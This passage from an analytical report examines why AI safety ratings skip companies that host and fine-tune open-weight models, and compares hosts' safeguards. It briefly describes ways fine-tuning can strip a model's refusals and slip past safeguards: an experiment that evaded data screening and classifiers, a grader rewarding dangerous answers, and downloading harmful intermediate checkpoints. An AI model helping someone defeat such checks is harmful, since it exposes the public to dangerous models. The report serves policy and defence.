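The raters largely accept this. The Future of Life Institute calls its inability to verify companies' claims "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It also says it chose indicators for which public evidence could reveal meaningful differences between companies, and left out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. SaferAI's researchers accept a similar limit on their scores for companies' promises.

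The choice of indicators helps explain why the fine-tuning entries mostly list models that people can tune or download. That information is public, whereas companies seldom publish refusal rates for models their customers have tuned. An outsider can partly assess refusals by paying for a fine-tuning job and testing the resulting model, as Fraser and colleagues did. Separating the model's own refusals from the filter's effect would require running the same test with the filter off, and on a hosted service only the company can switch it off.

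## Why are companies that host open-weight models not rated?

All four ratings select only from companies that develop AI models, so they exclude companies that only run and fine-tune other developers' models, regardless of their safeguards. Some large hosts are scored as developers, but those scores cover little of their hosting.

### How each rating chooses companies

The FMTI began in 2023 with ten companies. According to *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team wanted established companies that had built the most influential foundation models and that differed in how openly they released models, whether their models produced text or images, and whether they were start-ups or technology giants. It didn't look for companies with different roles, such as training a model or hosting one. The UK's competition regulator had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organisations,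 but the team chose only ten companies because a few developers controlled most of the market.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers and scored 13. They considered only companies that had released a foundation model that year, which ruled out universities, nonprofits and inactive developers. Only seven agreed to report on themselves, down from 14 in 2024, so they chose six more. They picked xAI and Anthropic because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for its image models, and Mistral to represent Europe.

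That left ten companies, and Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, which is a weak excuse, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) focus on them too. A third said it didn't view itself as an AI developer, and an independent host could truthfully say the same. Wan and colleagues don't reveal which company gave which answer.

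The team could still score a company that declined to write a report, as it did with Anthropic. Microsoft, which ran the Homes.com fine-tuning job, wasn't scored because it declined and the team didn't include it among the six companies it scored without a report.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute looks for companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, it consulted the April 11 rankings from Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why it included Mistral, the only European company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research".

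AI Lab Watch has a looser rule for which companies it rates. In his launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman wrote only that he had evaluated "some frontier labs", meaning companies that develop the most advanced models. A year later, he announced a replacement scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* without explaining his choice of companies. All seven companies on the July 2025 version develop their own models.

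SaferAI rates only companies that have published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues rated the 12 that had done so after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Another six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the promise but not published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. All eight went unrated instead of scoring zero, so a company could avoid a bad score from SaferAI by never publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, graded DeepSeek and Mistral on their safety frameworks although neither had published one, and gave both an F.

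### Together AI under the four rules

None of the four ratings includes Together AI, an American company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and fine-tunes them for customers. It has released some models, but its main business is serving models that other companies developed.

| Rating | Where Together AI drops out | What could bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI | It isn't known for a prominent foundation model of its own | Releasing one |
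| AI Safety Index | It doesn't compete to build the most capable models | Training a model that ranks near the top of Arena |
| AI Lab Watch | It isn't a frontier developer | A decision by whoever runs the site |
| SaferAI | It isn't one of the 12 companies that kept the Seoul promise | Publishing a framework, if SaferAI accepted companies that made no promise at Seoul |

Arena's rankings credit a model to its developer. If an open-weight model reached the top of the list and most businesses used it through Together AI, the developer would become a candidate for the AI Safety Index and Together AI would not. The FMTI's original test of influence has the same effect because it counts the models a company has built. A host could fine-tune thousands of models for customers without becoming any more influential by that test.

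If Together AI released a prominent model, the FMTI team would add the company to the index but score it only on that model, not on its hosting business. Together AI could then earn points for describing its own training data while disclosing nothing about how it screens the data that customers use to fine-tune Llama or Qwen.

SaferAI's rule is the easiest for a host to meet, because a company can write a safety framework without training a model. The framework could state which models the host will not fine-tune and what tests a tuned model must pass. SaferAI would still have to relax the condition about Seoul and decide how to apply to hosts the criteria it wrote for developers.

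### Hugging Face as a developer

Of the companies best known for hosting open-weight models, only Hugging Face has received its own score. It runs the Model Hub, a website where people publish and download these models. The FMTI team scored it in 2023 as the developer of BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration.

Hugging Face started and led BigScience but didn't build the model alone. The team acknowledged this and put BigScience's logo in its charts, but it used Hugging Face's name in the text because it wanted a company it could assess again in later years. Yet Hugging Face is neither among the 13 companies scored in 2025 nor among the nine that Wan and colleagues name as missing.

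In 2023 Hugging Face came second, behind Meta, largely because BigScience had been open about how it made BLOOMZ. Hugging Face earned 21 of the 32 upstream points, more than any other company. It got six of the seven points on data labour, the work people do to create training data. Volunteers had done this work for BLOOMZ. Hugging Face earned no points for disclosing the model's risks or mitigations, and one of five for its usage policy.

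For the downstream indicators, the team considered one main channel through which each developer's model reached its users, and for BLOOMZ that was the Model Hub. But the team was still assessing BLOOMZ, so the single point for usage policy doesn't measure how Hugging Face treats the many other models on its site, including any that people have fine-tuned to remove refusals and then uploaded.

Meta's channel was Microsoft's Azure cloud service, because Meta had named Microsoft its preferred partner for Llama 2. Microsoft's disclosures as a host could therefore affect Meta's score, although Microsoft had no score of its own that year.

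### Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft

The large cloud companies both develop models and run other developers' models for customers. This table shows what each rating assessed in the latest edition this report covers.

| Company | FMTI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Not rated | Not rated | Amazon's safety framework |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's safety framework |
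| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Declined | Not rated | Microsoft | Microsoft's safety framework |

Amazon's 39 points in the FMTI are for Nova Premier and don't cover what Amazon does when a customer fine-tunes another company's model on Bedrock, such as Claude 3 Haiku. The AI Safety Index uses that service as evidence about Anthropic and doesn't grade Amazon. If Amazon stopped screening customers' data for Claude 3 Haiku, the reviewers would have a reason to lower Anthropic's grade. SaferAI rates Amazon at 18%, but for a framework whose safeguards apply to Amazon's own frontier models.

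Three of the four ratings name Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops Gemini. Google's cloud business, a separate operation, sells access to Gemini and to other companies' models. The AI Safety Index's evidence on fine-tuning covers only Google's own models, not those it hosts for other developers.

The Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba under the name of its cloud business, Alibaba Cloud. The D- grade is based mostly on evidence about Qwen, though a customer could reasonably take it as a grade for the cloud service. The institute does credit the company with a safety strategy that involves both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team, which comes closer to hosting than anything the entry says about fine-tuning.

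In the Homes.com job, Microsoft fine-tuned a Mistral model for CoStar. None of the four ratings covers both Mistral, the developer, and Microsoft, the host. The FMTI and the AI Safety Index include Mistral, and AI Lab Watch and SaferAI include Microsoft. Anyone judging the job would have to combine two ratings with different criteria, and neither includes a score for the checks that Microsoft ran on CoStar's data.

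### Which reasons the raters give

The selection rules don't mention hosts, so they give no reason for leaving them out. The raters do say that they are concerned with frontier capability, and the FMTI team says that it scores each developer on a single model. Scarce evidence and small staffs are two other possible reasons, but these are mostly inferred from how the raters work.

The Future of Life Institute focuses most explicitly on capability, selecting companies by the strength of their models. It made an exception for DeepSeek because of what DeepSeek was trying to build. Stein-Perlman writes on his site that he worries about future powerful AI causing an "existential catastrophe", and Stelling and colleagues assess plans for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It makes sense for all three to begin with the companies that create new capabilities.

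But this concern alone doesn't rule out hosts. DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5 are flagship models with open weights, so a host that fine-tunes them works with the same capabilities that got their developers rated. To leave the host out, a rater also has to assume that the developer's decisions matter much more than the host's. That assumption is fair for a closed model, whose developer can decide who may fine-tune it and on what terms, but it is weaker once the developer has published the weights.

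The choice to score a single model explains more of why the FMTI does not rate hosts. Its team knew about hosts from the start. In 2023, it called cloud providers "deployers" and advised them to press developers for more transparency when negotiating contracts. It also suggested that distribution channels could tell developers how people use their models. In both cases, the team saw hosts as a way to get information from developers or pass it to them.

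Under the 2025 rules, a developer can often earn a point by naming the company that holds information the developer lacks. For example, a developer gets the point if it says that only its cloud host knows how customers use the model. This is fair to the developer, but the information stays private because the team has no indicator for asking the host.

Scarce public evidence is a less convincing explanation, because two raters that faced this problem limited their criteria but still rated the companies. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on weight security for lack of public evidence. When a commenter on Stein-Perlman's launch post argued that Google's security was better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, Stein-Perlman agreed but said he couldn't find objective criteria that would capture this from public information.

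The ratings also include developers that disclose little. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the FMTI's 34 upstream points, and the team still published their scores. Only SaferAI leaves out companies for lack of a document. Stelling and colleagues rate only frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others, and counting everything could favour the larger ones. Most of the raters could have scored hosts on what they disclose about fine-tuning, or marked them down for disclosing nothing.

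Staffing limits how many companies these projects can rate. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone, wrote in 2024 that he could add more labs but expected better presentation to matter more. According to a notice he added to the site's front page, he had stopped maintaining it by September 2025, so a host could join the scorecard only if he returned or handed it to someone else. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores for 12 companies, or over 8,000 words per company. The 2025 FMTI took its team a year to complete.

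AI agents may reduce this work. Wan and colleagues had one search for public information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that only experts could reliably reject, so the team still had to check its findings.

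But even with more staff, the raters probably wouldn't have added hosts. Wan and colleagues name nine missing companies, which were all on a list of foundation model developers, and those would have been the obvious ones to add. Stein-Perlman spoke of adding "more labs". The Future of Life Institute plans to cover more regions and companies "as the frontier landscape evolves", which suggests that it too would add developers first.

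## What would the existing criteria show if they were applied to hosts?

The existing criteria would separate hosts that describe some safeguards from hosts that describe none, but they would give little idea of which host is safest. This comes from a small trial, done for this reference, on four services that fine-tune open-weight models: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Together AI and Tinker. The trial was one reading of their public documentation and terms as of October 7, 2026, and some of the copies read were already several months old. It didn't involve fine-tuning a model or testing a safeguard.

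### Four services that fine-tune open-weight models

In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added support on its Bedrock service for fine-tuning two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). In August, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed both, along with Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite.

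As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. All four were in public preview, a stage before full release.

Tinker belongs to Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows customers to fine-tune their own models, the company's, or those of other developers. Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* explains how customers can run a tuned model on Together AI's servers or download it.

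Fireworks AI also fine-tunes open-weight models, including the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, for customers, but the trial doesn't assess its safeguards. The trial also leaves out Hugging Face.

The table covers five kinds of safeguard and also shows whether customers can download the tuned weights. "Not mentioned" means the documents consulted for that service say nothing about it. "Not checked" means the answer would normally be in a document the trial didn't include, such as Together AI's terms of use, so this entry shouldn't count against the company.

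| Field | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry (open-weight models) | Tinker | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Documented as optional | Not checked |
| Test of the tuned model | Documented | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not checked |
| Output filter | Documented, for detecting harmful answers | Documented, if content filtering is on | Not mentioned | Not checked |
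| Customer checks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Documented: customers declare that they aren't under sanctions | Not checked |
| Enforcement | Documented: suspension | Not checked | Documented: suspension and termination | Not checked |
| Download of tuned weights | Not mentioned | Documented as absent from the older serverless service | Documented: the company may allow it for certain open models | Documented: allowed |

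### Amazon's test and its limits

Amazon's documents are the only ones in the trial that mention a test that could cover tuned open-weight models. The entry is based on one sentence in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which warns customers that they may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job. A job can fail if automated tests find that the model's answers conflict with the original developer's licence terms and policies. AWS doesn't name the models covered, but the wording is broad enough to include Qwen and gpt-oss.

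AWS doesn't explain what the tests contain or how many bad answers a model can give before it fails. The standard is also unusual because it comes from the developer's documents. If a developer's licence and policies set few limits on use, AWS may have little to enforce. A fine-tuning job could then fail for harmful behaviour that would pass in a job based on another company's model.

AWS runs classifiers on customers' requests and models' answers. These programs estimate whether a text is harmful and in what way. AWS says this "may include" models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock. If a customer sends a model an image that appears to contain child sexual abuse material, AWS blocks the request and may report it to the authorities. For other harmful content, AWS describes detection but doesn't promise to block anything.

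AWS may also share the classifiers' results with the model's developer, but not the customer's requests or the model's answers. If Alibaba received these results, it could learn how often customers seemed to be misusing Qwen on Bedrock.

The data screening field doesn't cover a risk in Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, either another AI model or the customer's own code, that scores the model's answers. A file of ordinary chemistry questions could pass any screening and still produce a harmful model if the grader gave its highest scores to the answers with the most dangerous details. A host would have to examine the grader too, or rely on its own test of the finished model.

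### Microsoft's checks may not cover open-weight models

Microsoft gives the fullest account of data screening and model testing, but it concerns OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often it produces violent, sexual or hateful content, or content about self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the result of whether the model can be deployed.

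Microsoft doesn't specify there whether it runs the same checks on open-weight models. Its fine-tuning guide, which covers those models, describes automatic checks on an uploaded file, but they concern its format, text encoding and size. The guide mentions safety evaluations only in a note about pausing jobs, which customers can do only with OpenAI models.

There is no good basis for assuming the checks covered the Ministral-3B model that CoStar fine-tuned for Homes.com, although they may well run on every model. Microsoft may have screened the data and tested the result, or it may have checked only that the file was in the right format.

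Filtering is better documented. Microsoft screens requests and answers in real time for models on its serverless service if content filtering is on. It applies filters to OpenAI's models by default, though customers can configure them. It also offers a tool that attacks a customer's application and rates the answers from very low to high risk. A careful business could learn more about its tuned model from these ratings than from a simple pass or fail, but a customer who wanted a harmful model would have no reason to use the tool.

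Amazon and Microsoft both offer fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b. Comparing the two services on this model would be useful because the developer's safety training is the same, so the hosts' own measures would explain more of any difference. Amazon documents a test that can fail a fine-tuning job, while Microsoft's guide describes only the file checks. The comparison would be imperfect because Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning of the model, while Amazon's documents describe reinforcement fine-tuning.

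### Tinker's terms give the company rights, not duties

Thinking Machines Lab's terms give it "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do and upload, including their training data, using software or human reviewers. The company could therefore examine every training file or none without breaking its terms. The table records this as optional screening, which is generous. It would be a mistake to score such a clause like a working check, because a company can add one with little effort.

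The enforcement terms are more specific. The company can suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone else, could expose someone to legal liability, or breaks the acceptable use policy. The policy prohibits using the service to promote hatred, violence or harm, which would include fine-tuning a model for that purpose. Customers also have to give accurate account information and confirm they aren't on a sanctions list, but the terms don't mention verifying either.

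Thinking Machines Lab normally gives customers 30 days after a contract ends to download stored data and tuned weights, but not if it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. The company can therefore withhold tuned weights from an abusive customer, but only those the customer hasn't already downloaded.

Thinking Machines Lab's terms leave most of the responsibility with the customer. The company accepts no responsibility for creating tuned models, or for other developers' models beyond making them available. Customers are responsible for their training data and for how they use the results.

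Mistral, a developer, takes a similar position. After the AI Safety Index gave it a failing grade, the company told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. It said businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its open-weight models, and can build in "the specific safety controls their context requires".

Mistral has a point, because a business knows its own users. A hospital and a property website need different filters, and neither Mistral nor a host can easily design both. But if both the developer and the host leave safety to the customer, only the customer is responsible for it. That could work for CoStar, which wants a reliable home search, but not for a customer who intends to cause harm.

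Thinking Machines Lab is also a developer. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to weights it makes available and to modified versions of them. As with Microsoft, a rating of the company's own models could leave out its hosting.

### Downloads and earlier versions

After a fine-tuning job, a Together AI customer can download the whole tuned model. If the job used a common method called LoRA, the customer can instead download an adapter, a file that holds only the changes. Anyone who has the original open-weight model can add the adapter to it and get the tuned version.

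There are good reasons to let users download their adapters. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, recommends Together AI's approach for reproducibility, since a researcher can share the adapter and others can repeat the work. Models tuned through OpenAI's service stay on its servers. But someone who has trained away a model's refusals can share the adapter just as easily, and Together AI couldn't then filter the model's answers or switch it off.

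Together AI also lets customers download checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. A host that tests only the final version could therefore miss a harmful checkpoint. For example, a customer could train a model on harmful examples and then on harmless ones that restore its refusals. The final version might pass the host's test, but the customer could download an earlier checkpoint that would fail it.

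Amazon and Microsoft give customers access to checkpoints too. When a customer pauses a job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft finishes its safety evaluations before it makes the checkpoint available, so it evidently tests some unfinished models. Amazon doesn't explain whether its tests cover checkpoints.

The documents don't establish whether Bedrock's customers can download tuned weights. HKU SPACE's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article, describes the tuned files as stored in a "model provider AWS account" and encrypted with the customer's key. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that customers can't simply copy them.

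Customers can also upload their own weights to a host. Together AI accepts models from outside its own catalogue, and Tinker's terms allow for customers' own models. Someone could fine-tune a model at home, with no checks, and then pay a host to run it. The host couldn't screen the training data because it would never receive it, but it could still test the model on arrival, filter its answers and watch for abuse.

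### The AI Safety Index's indicator applied to hosts

The index's fine-tuning indicator already covers some of a host's work. The December 2025 evidence, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), lists fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock in Anthropic's entry, with the comment "Safety mitigations are in place." A rater could write a similar entry for Amazon, listing gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, with the same comment.

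As with developers, the comment would fit nearly every host with any safeguards. Amazon would qualify because of its classifiers and its automated tests, which can fail a job. Microsoft would qualify because of its content filter, although the filter may be off. Thinking Machines Lab might qualify too, because it has the right to review data and suspend accounts, although it may never use that right. All three would look equally safe in the evidence, despite these differences in the safeguards they document.

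The institute's rule on silence wouldn't help, because it covers only whether the public can fine-tune or download a model. Hosts advertise their fine-tuning, so access is rarely in doubt, but they don't mention safeguards.

Tinker's terms don't mention an output filter, so a rater would have to guess whether it has one and could be wrong either way. The rater could conclude that there isn't one, or could credit Tinker with one based on the index's separate assumption that core filters stay active during hosted fine-tuning.

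Downloads cause a more basic problem, because the indicator separates hosted fine-tuning from a full release of weights, and a Together AI job has features of both. The training happens on the company's servers, which suggests that the filters are active, but the customer can then download the weights. Only the customer receives them, so this isn't a public release either. An entry that called the service hosted fine-tuning would describe the training accurately but mislead readers about what happens afterward.

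The part of the indicator about tamper resistance doesn't suit hosts. The institute's December 2025 evidence describes gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen3 family as having "No tamper-resistant safeguards". OpenAI and Alibaba trained those models, so Amazon and Microsoft can't change what the developers built into them. If a rater copied the remark into the hosts' entries, it would count equally against Amazon and Microsoft, even if their own checks were very different.

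Hosts have some influence here because they choose which models to offer. A host could decline to fine-tune a model that can provide dangerous biological information, or prefer one whose developer had filtered that information out of the training data. The host would get no credit for this choice under the indicator. The choice would be a modest safeguard, since customers could download the riskier model and fine-tune it elsewhere.

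### Three transparency indicators applied to hosts

The FMTI's indicator on enforcement methods suits hosts best, because a host can describe how it enforces its rules on use without having trained a model. AWS would probably earn the point. It says that classifiers flag possible violations, that it emails the customer for an explanation, and that it may suspend customers who don't reply or won't comply. Thinking Machines Lab probably would too, for its account of monitoring, suspension and termination. The trial didn't cover Microsoft's or Together AI's terms, so it gives no basis for scoring either company.

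A customer would still learn little about fine-tuning from the point, since neither company has to report on it separately. The index's companion indicator on enforcement statistics might be more informative, but none of the documents in the trial contains a figure for rejected training files, failed tests or suspended customers.

"Mitigations taxonomy" suits hosts badly because it covers the mitigations that a company used "when developing the model", and Amazon hosts Qwen but didn't develop it. Amazon could answer with whatever Alibaba has disclosed, which would only repeat the developer's report. It could list its own tests and classifiers, which would be more useful but fall outside the criterion. Or it could reply that it used no mitigations in developing Qwen, which would be true and might earn the point, because companies can earn it by stating clearly that there are none.

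It is even harder to say who developed a tuned model. The original developer provided the starting weights, the customer chose the examples and the host ran the training, so any of the three could plausibly claim that another was the developer. The index wouldn't resolve this, because it scores a flagship model from a single company, while a host's customers may produce thousands of private models that outsiders never see.

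The "open weights" criterion would produce the strangest results. A developer earns this point if the public can download its flagship model for free. Together AI lets customers download their tuned weights but doesn't release them to the public, so a strict scorer would award nothing. A lenient scorer might count the download as openness, and Together AI would then outscore a host that kept every tuned model on its servers. That would be fair in a transparency index, but a reader worried about fine-tuning could easily mistake the extra point for a sign of safety, even though the host loses control of a model once a customer downloads it.

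### Changing documents and missing tests

Amazon's documents changed during the months the trial covers. In June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of customer inputs or model outputs. By August, the version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* on AWS's European documentation site allowed AWS to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances, and had a section on models for which AWS will store them. A rater who relied on the June text would have given Amazon credit for privacy and marked it down for monitoring, and both judgements could have been out of date by August. The two versions may also apply in different regions.

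If a business signs a separate enterprise agreement with Thinking Machines Lab, that agreement overrides the public terms wherever the two conflict. Large customers could therefore face stricter or looser checks than the table shows, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

The comparison also covers only four companies, all American. Together AI's column is nearly empty, so most of the findings rest on three services. A fuller reading of the companies' terms and technical guides could show that several safeguards marked "not mentioned" are documented.

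To find out whether the safeguards work, a rater would have to go beyond reading, submit harmful training data to each service and test any resulting model. The hosts' rules may prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to use its services "for benchmarking or competitive analysis", so a rater who wanted to compare Tinker's safeguards with Bedrock's would probably need the company's permission.

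## Should hosts be rated, and in what form?

Raters should cover hosts, mainly to help customers who want a safe model. A rating would do much less to stop people who want a harmful one, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines.

### What hosts know and customers don't

During a hosted fine-tuning job, the host has the customer's training file, the tuned model and a record of who is paying. The model's developer usually has none of these. If training on a harmless file of customer-service conversations makes a model stop refusing many requests it used to refuse, only the host and the customer can find this out by comparing the model before and after, and the customer may not know to check.

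A host that screens every training file can still produce a harmful model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. Their method evaded both inspection of the training data and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. A rater who gave credit for screening alone would therefore overstate the protection.

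Customers can also choose between hosts. DeepInfra, which runs open-weight models for customers, counts more than 15 providers of the Kimi K3 model on OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. OpenRouter can pick a provider for its balance of price and speed, for the fastest response, or for its accuracy in calling other software, but none of these settings concerns safety. Those providers run Kimi K3 without fine-tuning it, and the market for fine-tuning is probably smaller. Still, a customer who wants to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b can choose at least between Amazon and Microsoft. The customer can easily compare their prices, but will find little information about what either company does to check the fine-tuned model.

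Criminals could also use the ratings to find the host with the worst score. This risk is probably small, since a criminal can already learn a lot about a host's checks by opening an account and trying a few fine-tuning jobs. Raters can reduce it further by publishing whether a safeguard works without explaining how to get around it.

In its published guidance, Partnership on AI already assigns each measure it recommends to particular kinds of organisation, including hosts. It recommends that hosts that run models online monitor use directly, because they can see it, and warn, suspend or report customers who break the rules. It also wants them to decide in advance when they would stop offering a model, and suggests that they publish regular reports with overall figures on use and violations.

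As model adapters, companies that support fine-tuning have a secondary role in filtering training data and testing for misuse. Together AI both fine-tunes and runs models, so it would have both sets of duties. The guidance is voluntary, and none of the four raters checks whether hosts follow it.

### Objections to rating hosts

Anyone with suitable hardware can avoid a host's checks by downloading the weights and training them privately. Partnership on AI accepts that hosts may be unable to monitor models that people run on their own devices. It adds that nobody knows how far users prefer cloud versions, for which they don't need their own hardware or expertise.

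This objection holds for a determined attacker. A flagship model such as DeepSeek's V4 needs far more computing power than a home computer has, but a well-funded group could buy or rent the machines to run it. A rater who presented a host's score as a measure of protection against terrorists would mislead people.

The objection is much weaker for well-meaning customers. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical consultations has no reason to avoid the host's checks, and may not know that its model could start answering questions about making illegal drugs, as the one in *SafeTune* did. If the host tests the model and warns the clinic, the clinic can fix the problem before a patient sees it. A rating that showed which hosts do this would help the clinic even if every criminal trained models at home.

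Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because journalists tend to cover the misuse of an AI system without asking whether anyone had altered the underlying model. They considered it plausible that people had used modified image models for at least some of the fake pornography and disinformation in the news. The lack of cases is a good reason to keep a rating of hosts small and cheap, but not to forgo one, because hosts' figures on how many tuned models fail their tests would be one of the few ways to learn how common the problem is.

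A third worry is that raters will reward restriction. Mistral complained of something like this in the AI Safety Index, and commenters made a similar complaint about AI Lab Watch's treatment of open weights. Williams and colleagues argue that if governments hold developers responsible for what others do to their models, developers may forbid more modifications than they need to and hold back useful work. A careless rating could have the same effect on hosts. The easiest way to get a perfect record on fine-tuning is to stop offering it, as OpenAI is doing, and the next easiest is to reject every doubtful job and forbid all downloads. Researchers who need to share their tuned models would then have to go elsewhere.

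Raters can avoid most of this through the way they score. A company that sells no fine-tuning should be left unscored, since a full score would reward leaving the market. Raters can report whether a host allows downloads without adding or subtracting points for it. They can also check whether a host blocks jobs it should allow, which would be more useful than another point for strictness to customers like the one on the developer forum whose harmless GPT-4.1 mini job failed a safety test.

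Small companies may struggle with the cost of reporting. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens start-ups most, and that some might leave the market or ignore rules they can't afford to follow. They are discussing legal duties for the people and companies that modify models, and they list hosts such as Amazon Bedrock as a separate group. A host can ignore a voluntary rating without breaking any law, but it may still lose customers to a larger rival with staff to fill in forms. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. A questionnaire for rating hosts should therefore be short enough for one employee to complete in a day or so, and the rater should first fill in what it can from public documents.

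The safeguards also cost money, whether or not anyone rates them. But testing the finished model needn't be a heavy burden, since OpenAI's test took about 13 minutes on the fine-tuning job that Fraser and colleagues ran.

The last objection is that responsibility belongs to the developer, who trained the model, chose to release it and knows it best. Partnership on AI makes developers primarily responsible for safeguards that are difficult to remove. Williams and colleagues expect that developers will need to be regulated, and would regulate others only where those others could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A rater therefore shouldn't mark a host down for Llama's lack of tamper resistance.

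But Williams and colleagues also doubt that developers can predict and guard against every modification. Only the company that runs the fine-tuning can take several of the measures they suggest for developers, such as vetting customers and watching for training data about chemical or biological weapons. When an open-weight model is fine-tuned on someone else's servers, that company is the host. Rating the host on those measures does not reduce the developer's responsibility for the original model.

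### Would a rating change what companies do?

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The index team changed something important each time, so the scores don't necessarily show success followed by failure.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
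| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The index team | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 41 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | Revised, with nine unchanged |

In 2023, companies got no points for practices they had not published. In 2024, they could earn those points by disclosing the practices in their reports to the index. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of the rise in scores. This new information accounted for about half of all the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

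The index clearly caused some of this disclosure, since the companies wrote the reports at the team's request. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes to produce them. It is less clear whether any company changed how it built or protected a model. Some of the new information was just that a company used no human labour to create its training data, which it could have said a year earlier if asked. The set of companies also changed between editions, and those willing to write a report in 2024 may have been more open to begin with. The team had no comparison group of similar, unrated companies.

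The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The questions were new, and the team added companies that disclose little, including xAI. Companies that stopped writing their own reports did not consistently lose more points than those that continued. Mistral stopped and lost 37 points, but Anthropic also stopped and lost only five, while Meta kept reporting and lost 29. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

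A rating of hosts would therefore probably lead them to disclose information in its first year or two, especially on simple questions such as whether they test tuned models, but they might not keep publishing it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

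Research on other industries gives a better idea of whether ratings change conduct. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies whose environmental record an independent agency had rated for investors. The agency expanded the scope of its ratings at one point, and because the companies hadn't chosen this, the effect of being rated was easier to separate from their own plans to improve. Chatterji and Toffel predicted that poorly rated companies would respond most, particularly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

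Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* summarises the finding that companies with poor ratings tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. It also describes later research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, which found that rated companies cut emissions even more when their peers were rated too, and that having rated peers could also affect unrated companies. If hosts behaved the same way, a rater could cover only the largest ones and still have some influence on smaller companies without requiring paperwork from them.

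Good ratings may lead companies to behave less responsibly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of the first social ratings of companies, which the agency KLD issued in the early 1990s. Companies that KLD rated favourably later behaved less responsibly. Raters should therefore be careful about giving hosts easy points. If most hosts got full marks for saying that they have safeguards, as most large developers did on the FMTI's downstream mitigations, they would have little reason to do more and might do less.

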